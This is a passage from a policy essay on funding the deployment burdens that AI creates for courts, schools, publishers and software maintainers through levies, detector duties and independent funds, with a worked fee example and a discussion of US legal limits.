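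If the duty applies only once a working countermeasure exists, developers have little reason to look for one. A law could avoid this by making them pay for research into large burdens that nobody yet knows how to reduce.

### Which companies should be covered

California used to exempt AI systems with up to a million monthly users and has since dropped the exemption. A threshold based on user numbers doesn't account for how much work each user creates for others. If a legal start-up had 5,000 customers who each filed 20 complaints a month, courts would receive 100,000 complaints a month from them, even though the company would be far below a million-user threshold.

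Another option is to scope the duty by computing power. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes two higher tiers. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

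These thresholds suit the bill's purpose of preventing catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures 50 people. They are a poor fit for deployment burdens, because a much smaller model can write a plausible lawsuit or a report of an imaginary flaw. The bill's rule of counting affiliated companies together over 36 months is worth copying, because it means a developer can't stay under the thresholds by splitting itself into small firms.

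Different duties need different thresholds. A duty to provide a detector could reasonably apply to every company that offers an image generator to the public, if small companies may share one. A duty to pay should depend on revenue, which accountants already audit. A duty to give defenders early access should depend on capability, and could apply when tests show that a new model finds a much larger number of serious flaws than any model already on sale.

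Thresholds can also create sudden jumps in what a developer owes. Suppose a levy takes 0.5% of all revenue from every developer that earns more than $50 million. A company with revenue of $49.9 million owes nothing, while one with $50.1 million owes about $250,000 and might have kept more money by turning a customer away. If the levy applied only to revenue above $50 million, the second company would owe $500.

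Many chatbots run on another company's model, so a levy would have to settle which company to charge. Britain's levy on gambling companies charges both online operators and the firms that license gambling software. An AI levy could also charge both companies, as long as it didn't charge them for the same dollar. If a start-up earned $5 million and paid $2 million of it to the model's developer, the start-up would be charged on $3 million and the developer on $2 million. A law firm that only uses a chatbot wouldn't pay the levy, but it would still have to check its own briefs.

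A duty is harder to apply to open-weight models because a free release may bring in no revenue and the developer can't control the copies. California's SB 1000, as described by Morrison Foerster, has a procedure for altered systems. A provider that knows an identifiable licensee has disabled the required marks has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If it does neither, or doesn't report back, the provider must tell the state's attorney general. But providers don't have to monitor licensees, and someone who downloads a model anonymously can rarely be identified.

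A developer of open-weight models can do the most before release, by building in a watermark and depositing a working detector with a public body. Cloud companies that run these models for paying customers could pay a levy on that revenue. The fund would still have to cover the burden from copies run on private computers, so companies that didn't cause that burden would be paying for it. If that share became large, general taxation would be a fairer way to pay for it.

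### What developers should owe

A developer could satisfy a duty to supply "a detector" with a nearly useless one, so the law needs to specify accuracy. A rule for photographs might require a detector to flag no more than one genuine picture in 1,000 and to find at least 90% of marked pictures after compression and resizing. A tester would need about 3,000 genuine photographs with no false flags to be reasonably confident that the detector met the false-flag limit, because a detector that flagged one genuine picture in 1,000 would still have a 5% chance of making no errors on 3,000 (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

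The legislature needn't set these figures itself. Nemecek and colleagues point out that the US Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency set limits for pollutants. But no standards body has yet defined in numbers how robust a watermark must be. Until one does, a rule has no benchmark to refer to, and it is more realistic to require developers to publish their test results than to reach a particular score.

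Money is a better remedy than model credits when the burdened party needs staff more than software. If a law let developers pay partly in credits for their own models, it should value those credits at what they cost the developer to provide. A developer that spent $30 on computing to honour a $100 credit would have contributed $30.

Early access costs the developer little, but a small project may have nobody free to use it. Developers who owe such projects early access should therefore also owe them some engineering time.

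### Who should control the money

British gambling licences used to require a yearly contribution to research, education or treatment for gambling harm, but companies chose the amount, as the Gambling Commission explains. The four largest operators promised 1% of their gross gambling yield (the money they keep after paying out winnings) to GambleAware, an industry-funded charity, according to The Irish Times' *UK gambling firms face 120m tax for anti addiction measures* (2024).

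A compulsory levy replaced this system in April 2025. Online operators now pay 1.1%, which is hardly more than the largest had promised. The bigger changes are that nearly every licensed operator has to pay and that the companies no longer choose who gets the money. Ministers set the rates and the Gambling Commission collects the levy. According to the British government's *Statutory gambling levy*, half goes to health services for treatment, 30% to public bodies for prevention and 20% to research.

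People who have suffered from gambling have less influence. GamCare's *The Statutory Levy* describes plans for an informal advisory group that would include some of them, but they could only advise, not vote. Their organisations can still receive money. England's prevention fund now lists 40 charities and groups, according to Tupikova's *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund* (2026). Two recent additions are a charity founded by bereaved families and the maker of an app that blocks gambling websites.

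Letting AI developers make the decisions would be quickest, because they know their models and can start building tools at once. But they tend to give what they already sell. Their security programmes, for example, offer large credits and small cash payments. A regulator is more independent and answers to elected politicians, but it can overlook the people it is supposed to help, as the FCC did with caller ID authentication.

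An independent fund could give the people who bear the burden a vote on its board. The board might have two members each from schools, court administration, publishing and software maintenance, along with three outside experts. Administrators rather than judges should represent the courts, because judges may hear cases involving AI companies. Developers could give evidence but not vote.

The members of such a board would all like more money for their groups and could use their positions to get it. Schools and publishers might also trade votes at the expense of software maintainers, who are far fewer. The law could guarantee each group a minimum share, bar members from voting on grants to their own institutions, and let the regulator set the size of the levy.

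Developers could also regain influence by selling tools to the fund. If the fund bought a developer's citation checker, part of the levy would go back to a company that had paid it, and courts might come to depend on that company. Open bidding and a preference for open-source tools would reduce that risk.

### How much to collect

The gambling levy's rates range from 0.1% for lotteries and pool betting to 1.1% for online gambling. An online casino with a yield of £10 million pays £110,000, while a physical casino with the same yield pays £50,000. The differences reflect operating costs and levels of harm, according to Gaming Intelligence. Nobody has to prove which company harmed whom. Operators that would owe less than £10 pay nothing, and the National Lottery is exempt because it already contributes under separate rules.

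In its first year, the levy raised just under £120 million. This was less than 1% of the industry's £17.5 billion yield (Evans, *UK gambling yield up 4% to £17.5bn*, 2026), but well above the £90–100 million the government had forecast (The ALLIANCE, *New statutory levy to tackle gambling harm*, 2024). The amount a fixed percentage raises depends on the industry's revenue and may not match the need.

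British packaging fees start from councils' estimated costs instead, so the total raised matches the need better. But hardly anyone has measured the extra hours of work that AI causes, and companies would probably dispute a rough estimate, as they have disputed cost estimates for European wastewater.

An AI levy could therefore start at a low fixed rate and switch to one based on estimated costs when better figures exist. It would need a review every year or two, because AI revenue could double while better models reduced the number of invented citations. The gambling levy's first review is due after five years, which would be too long for an AI levy. When a burden can be traced to one developer, such as disputes over its own detector, a charge for each event is better still.

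The gambling levy's fixed split gives about £60 million to treatment, £36 million to prevention and £24 million to research. Fixed shares stop the most visible service from taking all the money, though they also lock in a guess about what will work. An AI fund with the same split might spend 50% on staff time, 30% on shared tools and 20% on measuring burdens and testing countermeasures. That is a large share for research, but the fund would need the results to set its later charges.

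### Dividing $100 million among three developers

Suppose a law has to raise $100 million a year from three invented companies. Alder sells an expensive service to businesses. Birch runs a popular chatbot that most people use for free. Cedar sells cheap access to a model that other companies' software uses to write text in bulk.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $14 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion |
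| Users | 100 million | 850 million | 50 million |
| Words generated a year | 300 trillion | 200 trillion | 500 trillion |
| Fee if divided by revenue | $70 million | $25 million | $5 million |
| Fee if divided by users | $10 million | $85 million | $5 million |
| Fee if divided by output | $30 million | $20 million | $50 million |

Splitting the cost in proportion to revenue charges each company 0.5% of its sales, which all three can afford, but gives them almost no reason to reduce the burden. If Cedar halved its price and sold twice as many words, its revenue would stay the same, and so would its fee.

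If developers split the cost by number of users, each would pay ten cents per user per year. Birch would pay 1.7% of its revenue and Alder only 0.07%, so Birch might close some free accounts. That would hurt people who can't afford a subscription, most of whom burden nobody. User numbers are also easy to dispute, since one of Cedar's customers might be a marketing firm whose software writes to a million people.

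Setting fees by output looks closer to charging for pollution, but the fee on each item would be too small to deter anyone from sending a false report. At ten cents per million words, a 2,000-word report of an imaginary flaw would incur a fee of a fiftieth of a cent, while the time curl's volunteers spent on it would be worth $45 to $360 at $30 an hour. Cedar's total fees would still take 5% of its revenue and encourage it to make its model less wordy, which would hardly help the volunteers. The fund would also lose half its income if Cedar moved abroad and stopped paying, compared with a twentieth if fees depended on revenue.

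The revenue-based fee would give developers a better incentive if it were adjusted for something they can improve and outsiders care about. Suppose a laboratory asks each model for thousands of references and finds that 1% of Alder's are fake, 2% of Birch's and 4% of Cedar's. Multiplying each company's revenue by its error rate gives 14, 10 and 4. If the $100 million were divided in those proportions, Alder would pay $50 million, Birch $35.7 million and Cedar $14.3 million. If Cedar then halved its error rate, its fee would fall to $7.7 million, a saving of $6.6 million a year.

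A developer whose model invented no references would pay nothing under this formula, however many worthless flaw reports its customers sent. Only part of the fee should therefore depend on the test, although this weakens the incentive. If a fifth of the fee depended on it, Cedar would save $1.3 million. The laboratory would also need to keep changing its questions, or developers would train their models to answer those questions in particular.

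### Alternatives to a compulsory scheme

Courts could make developers pay without a new fund, but liability works better for a large loss with a clear cause, such as an AI agent that disables a hospital's website. A lecturer who spends 40 hours on suspicious essays loses $1,200 at $30 an hour, which wouldn't pay a lawyer for long. Copyright owners often have more at stake and can at least name the work they say a company copied. They had brought 87 suits against AI companies in the US by March 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need Learnright*, which expresses doubt that litigation alone will solve the problem.

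General taxation avoids the argument about what caused each burden. The public already pays for courts and most schools, so a legislature could simply increase their budgets. Taxes could also cover burdens from open-weight models and from companies that no longer exist. But taxes give developers no reason to reduce the work they cause, and a national budget is unlikely to support a volunteer programmer in another country.

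A Canadian MP asked how to pay for solving AI's problems "without it just going back onto the public", in an exchange recorded by openparliament.ca. The MP suggested a scheme like those for proceeds of crime, with money from misconduct funding research. That would be popular, but the income would fall whenever companies behaved better, and most deployment burdens don't involve misconduct by the developer.

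Voluntary programmes can start within weeks and change as fast as the models do. They have already paid for security engineers and teacher training. But a company can end them after a bad quarter, and its competitors don't have to join. The gambling companies' experience suggests large firms may accept a compulsory charge close to what they already give. Compulsion would make more difference to their competitors and to who controls the spending.

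The economist Joshua Gans proposed another approach, for creators whose work AI companies use for training, in his October 2026 essay "Permission to Learn". Companies could train on anything without asking, but creators whose losses exceeded a threshold could claim their lost profits after the model's release. The payment would be what they would have earned if the AI had never existed, minus what they actually earned. A novelist who would have made $42,000 but made $30,000 would receive $12,000 if that loss exceeded the threshold.

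An earlier Rotman School of Management article on the same idea describes creators as "effectively insured against loss", as long as the losses don't bankrupt the AI company. The scheme would also give companies a reason to prevent their models from reproducing the works they trained on, and would avoid millions of negotiations over works that each contribute very little.

Proving a claim is the scheme's weak point. Brinsa (2026), in *Involuntary Credit*, objects that the novelist would have to pay an expert before receiving anything. If the expert charged $15,000, a valid claim for $12,000 wouldn't be worth making. Gans's mathematical model assumes that everyone can see each creator's loss once the AI is on the market, so nobody in it has to pay an expert. Gans concedes that smaller creators may struggle to collect, and that the scheme would need legislation.

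For deployment burdens, the same formula would compare an institution's checking hours with those it would have spent if AI had never existed. At $30 an hour, the illustrative office's 2,000 extra hours are worth $60,000, and a software project's 200 hours are worth $6,000. With a threshold of $50,000, the office would recover its full loss, while the project would recover nothing. An office with a loss of $49,000 would gain by letting the loss grow past the threshold. Small institutions would be better off with fixed grants that don't require them to prove a loss.

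*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes an exclusive right to license works for AI training, which would also let creators sell permission in advance. Clerks and maintainers have no equivalent. A court, for example, can't sell permission to send it briefs.

### Small developers, prices and self-testing

Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in Techdirt in June 2026 that California's bill AB 412 would lock in the power of the largest AI companies. The bill would make developers identify the copyrighted works in their training data, which Mullin considers practically impossible because no complete list of such works exists.

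The objection is strong against any duty with a high fixed cost. If a detector costs $2 million a year to build and run, that is 20% of revenue for a start-up earning $10 million and 0.01% for a company earning $20 billion. A levy of 0.5% of revenue would take the same share from both, and exempting the first $50 million would spare the start-up entirely. Concern for competition therefore supports letting small companies share tools and basing payments on revenue, but it does not justify rejecting every duty.

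Developers would probably pass much of the cost on to their customers. If they passed on all of a 0.5% levy, a $20 monthly chatbot subscription would rise by ten cents. Some subscribers who never burden anyone would pay the increase, which is slightly unfair. But if developers pay nothing, the burden stays with taxpayers and volunteers, many of whom get nothing from the chatbot.

A developer that tests its own detector can choose easy samples or report only the best results. Nemecek and colleagues describe how other industries avoid this. For encryption products used by the US government, accredited private laboratories run the tests and a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, validates the results. The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire federally licensed verifiers, though to assess catastrophic risks rather than to test detectors. A verifier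 that wants its contract renewed has reason to please the developer, and the bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on the verifiers' independence. For detectors, it would be safer for the regulator to choose the laboratory and charge the developer for the tests.

### Legal limits on American states

An American state that required developers to publish information could face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that courts use one of three standards. Strict scrutiny requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive it. The Central Hudson test, which applies to commercial speech, requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The Zauderer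 test is the most lenient and allows reasonable requirements to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information.

Elon Musk's company xAI is testing these standards in its suit against AB 2013, a California law that makes developers summarise their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law but applied the Central Hudson test and warned that xAI might still win. The case is now before an appeals court, where California's attorney general argued that the disclosures help consumers choose between AI models and are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

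That argument would be weaker for a detector's error rates, because they mainly help teachers and editors, who may never buy the developer's product. A state could improve its chances by requiring developers to disclose facts, such as the share of genuine photographs that a detector wrongly flagged in a standard test. Requiring a company to assess how much its chatbot harms education would be riskier, because that is a judgement.

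A levy could face a free speech challenge even though it doesn't require anyone to say anything. In 1983, in *Minneapolis Star*, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on ink and paper that fell on a few large newspapers. A developer might argue that a levy on companies that generate text singles out a few speakers in the same way. No court has settled whether AI developers deserve the same protection as the press.

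States also have limited power over business elsewhere. xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, claiming, among other constitutional objections, that the state was regulating companies outside its borders (Jenner & Block, *DOJ joins xAI in lawsuit challenging Colorado AI Act*). The federal government asked to join the suit in April. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a milder one, so the case set no precedent. A state levy would be safer if it counted only sales within the state. If a state accounted for 3% of Alder's $14 billion, a 0.5% levy would cost Alder $2.1 million there.

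Congress could override state laws, but it hasn't passed a statute that does so for AI in general. The main attempts so far have come from the executive branch, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state AI laws, and EPIC replied that the agency has no such power.

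The task force can't strike down a law by itself. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's new AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department must first refer the law, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must grant an injunction. A state could therefore create a duty now, though it would risk a lawsuit and the loss of broadband money.

The FRONTIER Act would leave considerable room for a state fund. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, which are transparency about catastrophic risks, third-party auditing and incident reporting. A duty to pay for a court's citation checks falls outside all three. A state rule requiring outside laboratories to audit detectors is more doubtful, because a developer could argue that the ban on auditing rules covers it. The bill expressly protects state rules for deployers and users, but it doesn't mention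 levies on developers.

In November Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. A Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again.
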